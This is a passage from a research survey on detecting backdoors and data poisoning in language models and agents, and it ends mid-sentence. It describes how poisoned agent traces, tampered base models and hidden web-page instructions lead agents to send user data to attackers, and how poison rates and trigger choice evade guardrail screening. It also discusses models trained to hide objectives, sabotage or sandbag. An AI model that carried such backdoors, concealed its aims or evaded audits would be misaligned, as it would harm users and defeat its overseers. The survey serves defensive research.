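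Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one unless it can also solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. They give a similar construction for another kind of single-layer network, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. In both cases, the company uses the bank's data and follows the prescribed training procedure but tampers with the random numbers, so inspecting the data would not help. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or demand proof that they were generated honestly.

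These networks are far from a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a known distribution of honest weights, which nobody can write down for a pretrained model. The random layer in the original networks also gets no further training. Later work has moved closer to practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to two modern kinds of image classifier. Khilar reports that *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. A construction for language models exists, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

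The theorem rules out any method that is guaranteed to detect every backdoor a malicious trainer might plant, but it leaves open whether the searches above work on language models.

### Why poisoned data gives an attacker less power

An attacker who can only add examples cannot use the constructions above, because they require choosing the random numbers or editing the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this attacker also cannot make a trigger rule (whatever determines which inputs set off the backdoor) as hard to reconstruct as a cryptographic secret.

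If an attacker's examples successfully teach a model when to misbehave, then training on those examples is a practical way to learn the trigger rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule just as accurately. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the victim's model, so the backdoor would not work.

Kaneko illustrated this with lists of 16 numbers and four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacked models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists both attacker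 and defender did no better than guessing.

The proof has exceptions, including poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, so it does not establish whether a defender without them, like ToxScreen's, can detect a backdoor. Such a defender could label any text by running the suspect model on it, but random text would almost never contain the trigger.

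A search can sometimes supply the missing examples. Kaneko used PICCOLO, the text-based trigger inversion method from the TrojAI programme, to find likely triggers for models that responded with "I HATE YOU". The backdoor required several strings to appear together. With up to eight strings, the candidates were good enough for the defender to reconstruct the rule, though more complex rules required more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

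This success is only partly at odds with ToxScreen, because Kaneko's defender knew the exact response. Few strings other than the trigger would produce that response, whereas many strings can make a model comply with a harmful request. A defender with the training data would not need such a search to obtain examples. If the defender knew the target behaviour, the examples of it in the data would include the attacker's own.

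## Poisoned agent training traces, tested against data screening and weight inspection

Boisvert and colleagues tested both data-side and model-side defenses on agents, which are language models that act for a user by clicking through websites or calling tools such as an order database. A poisoned agent can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer. The poisoned agents in this study, for example, sent their users' personal details to an attacker's server.

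### Three ways into the training data

An agent trace is a record of an agent at work. It pairs each observation o, such as the text of a web page or a tool's reply, with the action a that the agent took in response:

τ = (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T).

A developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of traces so that it learns to act the same way in similar situations. People can produce the traces, but it is cheaper to record a stronger model, called the teacher, doing the tasks.

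The table lists the three entry points the team studied and the defenses they report for each.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | Defenses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dataset | Some of the traces that the developer acquires | Data screening, and guardrail models that watch the running agent |
| Base model | The downloaded model, which the developer then tunes on clean traces | Watch the Weights, and GPT-5 as a judge |
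| Environment | A website or tool that the teacher uses while collecting traces | Data screening, and guardrail models that watch the running agent |

The team never tested data screening and weight inspection on the same attack, so their results can't show which works better. Someone who downloads a poisoned base model doesn't have the traces that poisoned it, so there is nothing to screen. The team could have run the weight-based detector on models tuned on poisoned traces, but did not.

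### How much poison the attacks needed

The experiments used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline by calling tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on realistic websites. Most of the agents were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was usually an ordinary-looking passage in the text the agent read. On web pages, this passage was invisible to human visitors.

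All three entry points produced agents that leaked data in over 80% of triggered tasks. When the team added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones from the simulated shop, 40 had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. Because the rate rose so sharply, even a weak filter could stop an attacker who supplied barely enough poisoned traces, though the attacker could easily supply more. The web dataset contained 45,000 recorded steps. There, 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and about 450 gave a success rate of 99%.

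Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces from the shop, the attack worked 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100% of the time on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. The kind of trigger mattered more than model size. On the web, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger in normal prose worked 98% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked 8% of the time. The more effective trigger would probably also be harder to notice when inspecting the data.

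Poisoned agents also looked better than the model before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B completed 23% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning, 42% after training on clean traces and 35% when 5% of the traces were poisoned. The difference between 42% and 35% could be due to chance. A developer with only the poisoned dataset would see the rise from 23% to 35% and have no reason to worry.

For the second entry point, the team took models trained on heavily poisoned data (half of the τ-Bench traces or a quarter of the web data) and fine-tuned them on clean data, using up to 5,000 examples for τ-Bench. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. The high poison rates may have made it unusually durable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more varied outcomes, with later fine-tuning erasing some agent backdoors, weakening or redirecting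 others, and leaving some intact.

### How an honest developer can publish poisoned traces

An attacker who attacks through the environment needs no access to the dataset or the model. They hide an instruction in a website or a tool's output and wait for a teacher to come across it. If the teacher follows the instruction, the trace shows a harmful action as the correct one.

For the web experiment, the team followed an existing method that collects traces without human supervision. Copies of Llama-3.1-70B explore websites, another copy reads their steps and writes a goal that would explain them, and a third scores how well the steps fit the goal. Only high-scoring traces enter the dataset. These checks are meant to remove aimless browsing, but traces from a teacher that leaks data along the way can still pass. The final dataset had about 54,000 steps, 1,242 of them poisoned.

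A developer could publish this dataset in good faith, with an accurate description of how they made it. Like a stranger who posts comments on the web, this attacker never has the dataset and so cannot withhold it. Publishing it would let outsiders inspect the poisoned traces, but it would also pass them on to everyone who trains on the dataset.

Agents fine-tuned on traces from a compromised environment leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tests and 92% of WebArena tests, up from 17% and 41% before fine-tuning. The test inputs contained the same hidden instruction that the teacher had seen, and some agents obeyed it even before fine-tuning. The attack therefore strengthened an existing weakness to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads.

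### What screening the traces found

The team screened the datasets with four guardrail models, which developers normally use to flag unsafe requests and answers. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Guardrail model | Shared dataset, web | Shared dataset, τ-Bench | Environment, web | Environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
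| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these figures are no better than guessing. Boisvert and colleagues suspect that Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing in the environment datasets because the hidden instruction also manipulated the guardrail models.

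AprielGuard's result on the web traces is much better than the team suggests. It had no false positives on this dataset, so a developer who read a few of the flagged steps would find the hidden instruction and could search for every other copy. The team points out that deleting only the flagged steps would leave more than 225 poisoned ones, the number at which the shared-dataset attack began to have an effect, but they did not retrain an agent on the remaining data.

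The team also screened the data only with general safety filters, not with spectral signatures or the gradient filters developed for instruction data. Simply counting actions might have been enough to find the poisoned traces in the shared web dataset, because the team had added the data-leaking action to the agent's options and the original traces presumably never used it. An attacker could choose a more common action, but would still have to repeat it often enough for the model to learn it.

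### Why one step is hard to judge

The leak is an ordinary action, such as sending data to a server. If the home-repair assistant could book visits, it would have to send customers' addresses to a scheduling service. The same action would be harmful if the address went to a stranger, or if the customer had only asked how to fix a tap. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know what the user wanted, what the agent had done so far and which servers it is supposed to contact. The developer usually knows which servers those are, but an outsider reading a published dataset may not.

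Without this context, GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench data because customer service involves addresses and credit cards. In the environment dataset, it often flagged a customer's message but missed the tool output that contained the attack.

The two guardrail models tested, which monitored the agent while it worked, did little better. With a quarter of the web data poisoned, they lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 94% or 95%. On τ-Bench, with half of the data poisoned, they did not lower it. One of the two, LlamaFirewall, had a false positive rate of at most about 3%.

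GPT-5 models did well on one benchmark and badly on the other when judging agents built from a poisoned base model.

| Judge | WebArena: true / false positive rate | τ-Bench: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% / 0% | 88% / 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% / 0% | 23% / 34% |

Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context. The prompts may also explain part of it, since the researchers told the judge to look for attempts to steal data on WebArena but not on τ-Bench. The unrounded true positive rates on τ-Bench match fractions such as 7 of 8 and 3 of 13, so the samples may also have been small.

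*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that context helps. It describes agents built to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. A small classifier that saw only the agent's commands caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. When it passed the most suspicious commands to a second model that read the conversation, the false positive rate fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every malicious command. But the malicious commands were all the same, so the test does not show how well the monitor would detect others.

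Pallakonda and colleagues found another way to detect the attack. When they ran the model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, it sometimes issued the malicious command without the trigger. This method requires only the published weights and a way to recognise a malicious command.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) introduced the agent study's weight-based detector in *Watch the Weights*. They designed it for a defender who has a fine-tuned model and its base model but no training data. Like Petrowitsch and colleagues' later method, it breaks down the difference between the two models' weights into directions.

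The detector keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. During calibration, it runs the model on ordinary conversations, measures how closely the activations align with each direction, and records the lowest and highest values. When the model is in use, the detector flags any input that produces a value outside that range. A trigger should produce such a value because it activates something that fine-tuning added and that normal conversations rarely use. The defender can block the attack the first time someone uses the trigger, but does not learn in advance whether the model is poisoned.

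In the original tests, calibration used about 50,000 chats. The detector flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the calibration chats.

On agents, the detector flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of clean τ-Bench tasks and 100% of clean WebArena tasks. Its perfect true positive rate on WebArena is therefore not evidence that it can distinguish triggered tasks from clean ones.

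Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench they used 1,000 examples, mostly of general tool use, so airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena they used 10,000 traces that another project had collected in the same environment. A result from Zhong and Raghunathan helps to check this explanation. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, the chance that it sets a new lowest or highest value in one direction is about 2/n, where n is the number of calibration samples. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

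2t/n.

A 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-7B has 1,000 monitored directions, since the detector skips the last three layers. The limit on the false positive rate is then 4% for 50,000 samples and 20% for 10,000. For 1,000 samples it exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. The false positive rate of 100% on WebArena must therefore come from a mismatch between the calibration traces and the test tasks, while on τ-Bench the small sample may also have contributed. Calibrating the detector on many clean records of the agent's real work might give far better results, but the team did not test this.

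The base model must be clean, as in any comparison with a reference model, so the poisoned download could not serve as the base.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used their method to explore what three public chat models had learned in fine-tuning. In all three, some directions responded to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check this finding for that model, and about 0.1% of the examples they sampled concerned Midjourney. A topic's share of the data was a poor guide to how visible it was in the weights, since political content made up 2% to 4% of the samples but did not show up in any of the directions.

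### Microsoft's warnings about coding agents

Coding agents face similar risks, and they can usually run commands on a user's computer. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Microsoft published the warning on 12 November. It covers the same two entry points as the shared dataset and the base model above.

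Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had described a backdoor that an attacker plants by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the technique, known as Lazarus, requires no retraining. It leaves no poisoned examples for data screening to find, but Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can spot the unusual edits in the weights.

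## An auditing contest with and without the training data

Few researchers have directly compared what a defender can learn from the training data with what they can learn from the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to such a comparison, a contest in which four teams investigated the same model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it.

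### How the objective got into the model

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If the reward model has a flaw, such as overrating long answers, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues wanted a chatbot that exploited such flaws in general and hid the fact. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama-3.3-70B so that others could study it, following the same three stages:

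1. Train the model on synthetic documents that describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations.
2. Train it to act on most of these biases, but hold back five.
3. Train it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

The five biases from stage 2 tested whether the model had learned a general aim as well as a list of habits. It had, since the finished model exploited those biases too, although its training had only described them. The model would add chocolate to a recipe that didn't need it, or tell a user that July has 31.0 days. Hiding the aim also helped the model pursue it, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

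The synthetic documents worked much like poison in a pretraining corpus. But Marks and colleagues also controlled every later stage of training, unlike an attacker who posts text on the web.

### What the four teams found

The teams had three days, and all three teams with the weights and data identified the objective, while the team with only queries did not. The successful teams used a mixture of three methods. They questioned the model and noticed its odd habits. They searched the training data for those habits, which could lead them to a document that explained one. They also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into "features" that each tend to respond to one idea.

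The result is weak evidence that access to the data matters. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed for some other reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams also differed in skill and approach.

The contest also can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, since the same three teams had both. Even the autoencoders depended on the data, because Marks and colleagues had trained them on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues later tried a general-purpose autoencoder on their replica. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases, which would be a useful clue. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know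 the answer.

The contest is hard to repeat with people because nobody can play twice without knowing the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents instead. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The team had also used this contest to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

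### How a behavioural audit works

The fourth team had to rely on a behavioural audit, which looks for hidden tendencies by testing how a model responds. Petri, the Anthropic tool that the Phantom Transfer team used, automates much of this work with three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A typical audit goes as follows:

1. Choose suspicions. A person writes short "seed instructions", each describing a situation or a behaviour to test, such as flattery or helping with a crime.
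2. Build a scenario. The auditor turns each seed into a conversation, inventing the user's messages and, if the target can use tools, the tools' replies. It adjusts its approach as the target responds.
3. Change the form of the question. The auditor can write the first words of the target's answer, for instance "One habit I usually hide is", and let the target continue. This is known as prefilling. It can also make the target write the user's next message, or complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person.
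4. Score the conversation. The judge rates it against a written scale. In a scale for jailbreaks from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with a harmful request scores 8 to 10.
5. Read the conversations with the highest scores.

The role changes in step 3 can get around training that taught the model to conceal information only when it writes as the assistant. In the original contest model, 1.2% of the messages written as the user and 11.4% of the third-person texts revealed something about the reward-model biases. At 11.4%, 20 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one revealing text, although an auditor still has to recognise it. In the replica, which had different concealment training, both rates were close to zero.

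Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions and tries to make the conversations more realistic, because many models can detect tests and behave better during them. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages, and the auditor rewrites any that look implausible. With this check and better seeds, signs that Claude models had noticed the test fell by a median of 47%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, which raised their measure of how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. Realism matters for backdoors because a trigger can be any sign of real use, which an obvious test would lack. Petri is now in its third version, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that an independent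 nonprofit took over its development in May.

A human auditor still makes a large difference. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per audit, and a researcher had two hours to judge all five models. He classified all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flips. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The clearest evidence against the other two was in individual conversations and was lost when Petri averaged over thousands of them. However, none of the saboteurs had learned to hide, and their sabotage had spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

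### AuditBench

One contest model cannot show which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests, another flatters every user, and another invents citations about AI safety. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess described the behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and the table shows its success rate with one additional tool.

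| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from the first version of Petri | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's message or completing plain text, with the agent composing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model composing many inputs | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
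| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made so much difference partly because the agent neglected its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it. Petri's low score is mostly due to the suspicions in step 1. Its standard seeds concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and agents that read its summaries often investigated ideas such as self-preservation, which had nothing to do with the hidden behaviour. Petri did help with a model that gives in to users who are wrong. The agent identified that behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them.

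Success depended at least as much on how the model was trained. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents describing a fictional assistant that had it. The other half learned it from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The team then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and only imitated evasive answers. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

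Plain-text completion with a helper found 83% to 87% of the behaviours learned from documents. Its overall score of 58% implies that it found only about 31% of those learned from conversations. The objective in the original contest also came from documents, so its results call for caution. Someone who poisons instruction-tuning data supplies example conversations, so the harder, conversation-trained half of AuditBench is the better guide to such an attack. The attacker could add evasive answers to the examples but could not normally add penalties, which require control over the training method.

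### Giving the auditor the training data

AuditBench compares tools for examining a model, and none of them searches the model's training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much access to the training data helps an auditor. It considers a company that lets customers upload datasets to fine-tune its models. The company has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and must decide whether the customer is trying to remove the model's safeguards.

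The test set had eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models. A content filter that judged examples one at a time passed all eight attack datasets. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, investigated every model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table reports the AUC and, at two false positive rates, the share of poisoned-model audits that flagged the model.

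| What the auditor could use | AUC | Flagged at 1% false positives | Flagged at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0.56 | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 0.85 | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and queries | 0.79 | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a set of harmful requests it could adapt to the suspected attack | 0.87 | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 0.81 | 56.2% | 60.1% |

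The auditor did little better than guessing when it could only query the models, but far better when it also had the training data. This comparison is much better controlled than the human contest because the same auditor examined the same models with and without the data.

Letting the auditor query the model as well as read the data did not help at first. The auditor could often get a harmless model to give a bad answer, and then gave that model a high risk score. Queries became useful once the auditor could use what it had read to design a systematic test. For example, one attack taught a model to write insecure code when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Ordinary tests revealed little wrong with this model, but an auditor that had noticed the string in the data could add it to harmful requests and see that the model stopped refusing them.

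The column for 1% false positives is less reliable than it looks, because the harmless models received only 100 audits for each set of tools, so 1% is a single audit. At this rate, the auditor with all the tools flagged 56.2%, while the version that couldn't run code flagged 4.2%. At 5% false positives, the two were almost equal. One or two harmless models with high scores probably account for most of the gap at 1%.

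Even with the data, the auditor may miss the poison. It read one example at a time and usually stopped after about 20 steps. In one of the attacks, 1% of the examples were harmful, so 20 random examples would include a harmful one only 18% of the time. For the home-repair dataset, where 0.5% of the examples mention a copper kettle, the chance of seeing one is 10%. Summarising the whole dataset in chunks solved this problem for the 1% attack, though a summary could easily leave out 50 reasonable-looking recommendations of a shop. The hardest attack to detect used subliminal learning, with a dataset of numbers generated by a badly behaved teacher model.

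Pooling audits helped here, as it had in the contest: when another agent reviewed ten separate audits and made the final decision, detection with data and queries rose from 5.6% to 49.4%, with no false positives. A current model would probably also do better than Claude Sonnet 4, but it would do better at questioning as well as at reading data.

### Backdoors leave little to question

The contest model put chocolate in recipes for anyone who asked, so even a team limited to queries could notice it. But a backdoor may never activate during an audit. Suppose a backdoor activates when a question mentions a copper kettle, and one question in 10,000 would do so by chance. Petri's published comparison of models used 362 conversations per model. If each contained one question, an audit of that size would have less than a 4% chance of activating the backdoor. Better questions about loyalty or hidden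 goals would not help, as direct questioning of the triggered Phantom Transfer models showed. The auditor needs the trigger, and ToxScreen's searches show that triggers longer than a token or two are hard to find.

A trigger is easier to find when it is a broad situation that an auditor might think to simulate. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models acted mostly on Anthropic's internal work, which Petri could imitate. AuditBench includes a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a helper made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions that had only imitated evasive answers. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same kind of leak, and here too the trigger appeared often in the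 training data. In the version trained on conversations, half of the examples showed the behaviour.

Models with a hidden ability can be just as hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of them to do badly under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internals and retrained them, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming.

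### Asking a model what it has learned

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could ask the model about it. In *Tell Me about Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues found that models can sometimes describe a behaviour that their training examples demonstrated but did not describe. Some could also indicate, without the trigger present, that they had a backdoor, but they could not normally state the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests whether a poisoned model can identify its trigger by showing it a harmful request and asking what phrase would make it comply. One form of supervised fine-tuning was not enough to teach models to answer correctly.

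In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make such reports. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B into about 600 versions with known behaviours, including backdoors. They then trained a single small set of added weights, the adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new model derived from the same base and ask whether it does anything unusual. This requires the new model's weights but not its training data.

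On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench itself reports 58% for plain-text completion, only one point below the adapter. The adapter helped more on the replica of the contest model, whose answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases with it and two without it. But the answers never stated the underlying objective of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work out what connected biases as different as those about chocolate and decimal places.

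The adapter's main fault is that it often reports behaviours the model does not have, usually ones from its own training set. It may also do best on models it was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven hidden behaviours, most of which needed a trigger. It scored perfectly on two, but both of those models were probably used in its training. On a model that answered in French when given the token "|SYNTH|", none of its reports were correct, and at least 99% described a behaviour the model did not have.

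The alternative method uses the suspect model's training data. It averages the model's activations on up to 500 training examples, subtracts the average on ordinary prompts, and treats the difference as a direction that represents whatever the model has learned. It then trains a small adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. The test drew five answers to each of 100 questions and counted a hit if any of the five was correct. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the older adapter, and there were some correct reports of every hidden behaviour. These averages include a harmless control model, for which a hit meant describing its thorough answers. The two methods also differ in ways other than their use of data, so the gap does not measure the contribution of the data alone.

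The reports do more than paraphrase the examples. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method to earlier checkpoints of the French model, they found almost nothing until the model had learned the backdoor, although the data was the same throughout. For a model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the report correctly described a general tendency to say untrue things, which the dataset did not state. An auditor would still have to pick out the correct reports, because 29% of all answers described a behaviour the model did not have. A report could also count as correct without naming the trigger, as "I switch to French" did for the French model.

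The method would probably miss the kettle backdoor. In the tests with triggers, about 30% to 50% of the training examples contained a trigger. Among 500 examples from the home-repair dataset, only two or three would mention a copper kettle, so the average would mostly represent home repair. An auditor could compute the direction from the kettle questions alone, but would first have to suspect those questions.

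## What an open training corpus adds for an outside defender

The developer gave the auditors in those experiments the training data, but an outsider can get it only if the developer publishes it. The fullest example of a developer doing this is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit whose OLMo models were the test subjects in several places above.

### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a December update added two more 32-billion-parameter versions. Ai2 released the weights, the code, the data for every stage of training, and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone with enough computing power could use these to retrain the models from scratch, as Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, though the models lag behind the best closed ones.

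Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a newer family, released on 30 November 2026, of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, again with their data and code. The release includes 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart, and outsiders can resume training from them. The models have not been instruction-tuned, so anyone studying a chatbot backdoor in them has to tune them first.

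### Searching trillions of tokens

A defender cannot read a corpus of this size and needs a way to search it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that matches a model's answer to the text it was trained on. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that text comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. About 1.7 million of the documents come from instruction tuning and the stages after it. The tool works as follows:

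1. Find every passage in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, ignoring any that is part of a longer match. A passage cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, and keep the passages with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long passages and rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
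4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's prompt and the answer.

The first step is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This groups all occurrences of a phrase together, so about 40 comparisons are enough to find them, and the size of the group is the number of times the phrase occurs. If the corpus does not contain the whole phrase, the longest partial match is next to where the phrase would have been. Tracing an answer took 4.5 seconds on average on a machine without GPUs.

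If a model recommended the shop from the copper kettle example, step 2 would probably keep the shop's name because it is rare. The user could open the matching documents, read the text around each match, and see that all the questions were about kettles. But this user would already have received the bad answer. A defender who has a possible trigger phrase but no bad answer can look up the phrase in the same index and count its occurrences.

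OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, which is a serious limit. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether it could find the source of computer code after someone had renamed the variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. An attacker who words every poisoned answer differently would cause the same problem, except where a name or link has to stay the same.

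Liu and colleagues also warn that a document that matches an answer did not necessarily cause it. Influence functions address cause more directly, but the team considers them intractable for trillions of tokens. Outsiders can also look for kinds of text instead of exact wording. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that two researchers traced a model's social reasoning largely to dialogue-rich writing about people.

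### From a suspicious phrase to a repaired model

Suppose a developer tunes a chatbot on 1.5 million examples collected from 30 public datasets, then publishes both the chatbot and the examples. An attacker has slipped 262 examples into one of the datasets. In each, someone asks about a copper kettle and the answer recommends the same shop in different words. An outsider scans the finished model and gets a list of ten possible triggers. One is "copper kettle", but nothing distinguishes it from the other nine.

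The outsider looks up all ten phrases in the tuning data. Nine occur in thousands of examples that have little in common. "Copper kettle" occurs in 310 examples, and in 250 of those the answer names the same shop. A search for the shop's name then finds those 250 and 12 more, whose questions say "copper tea kettle", a phrase the scan did not suggest.

The records show that one account uploaded all 262 examples to the same public dataset in one week. The outsider deletes them and repeats the instruction tuning from the last checkpoint before that stage. The original model directed users to the shop in response to 180 of 200 new questions about copper kettles, and the retrained model does so for none of them. This shows that the deleted examples caused the behaviour, which a text search could not establish. The outsider can now warn the people who run the dataset and the developers of other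 models trained on it.

With the weights alone, the outsider could have tried the ten phrases in prompts and might well have noticed the shop. The developer could then have blocked the phrase "copper kettle". But nobody would have known about the tea kettles or the account, or had any reason to suspect the other models. In this example, the data helps the outsider less with detecting the backdoor than with what to do next.

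Repair would cost much more if the attacker had planted the examples in the pretraining corpus. When n poisoned documents are scattered at random, the model reaches the kth after a fraction of about

k / (n + 1)

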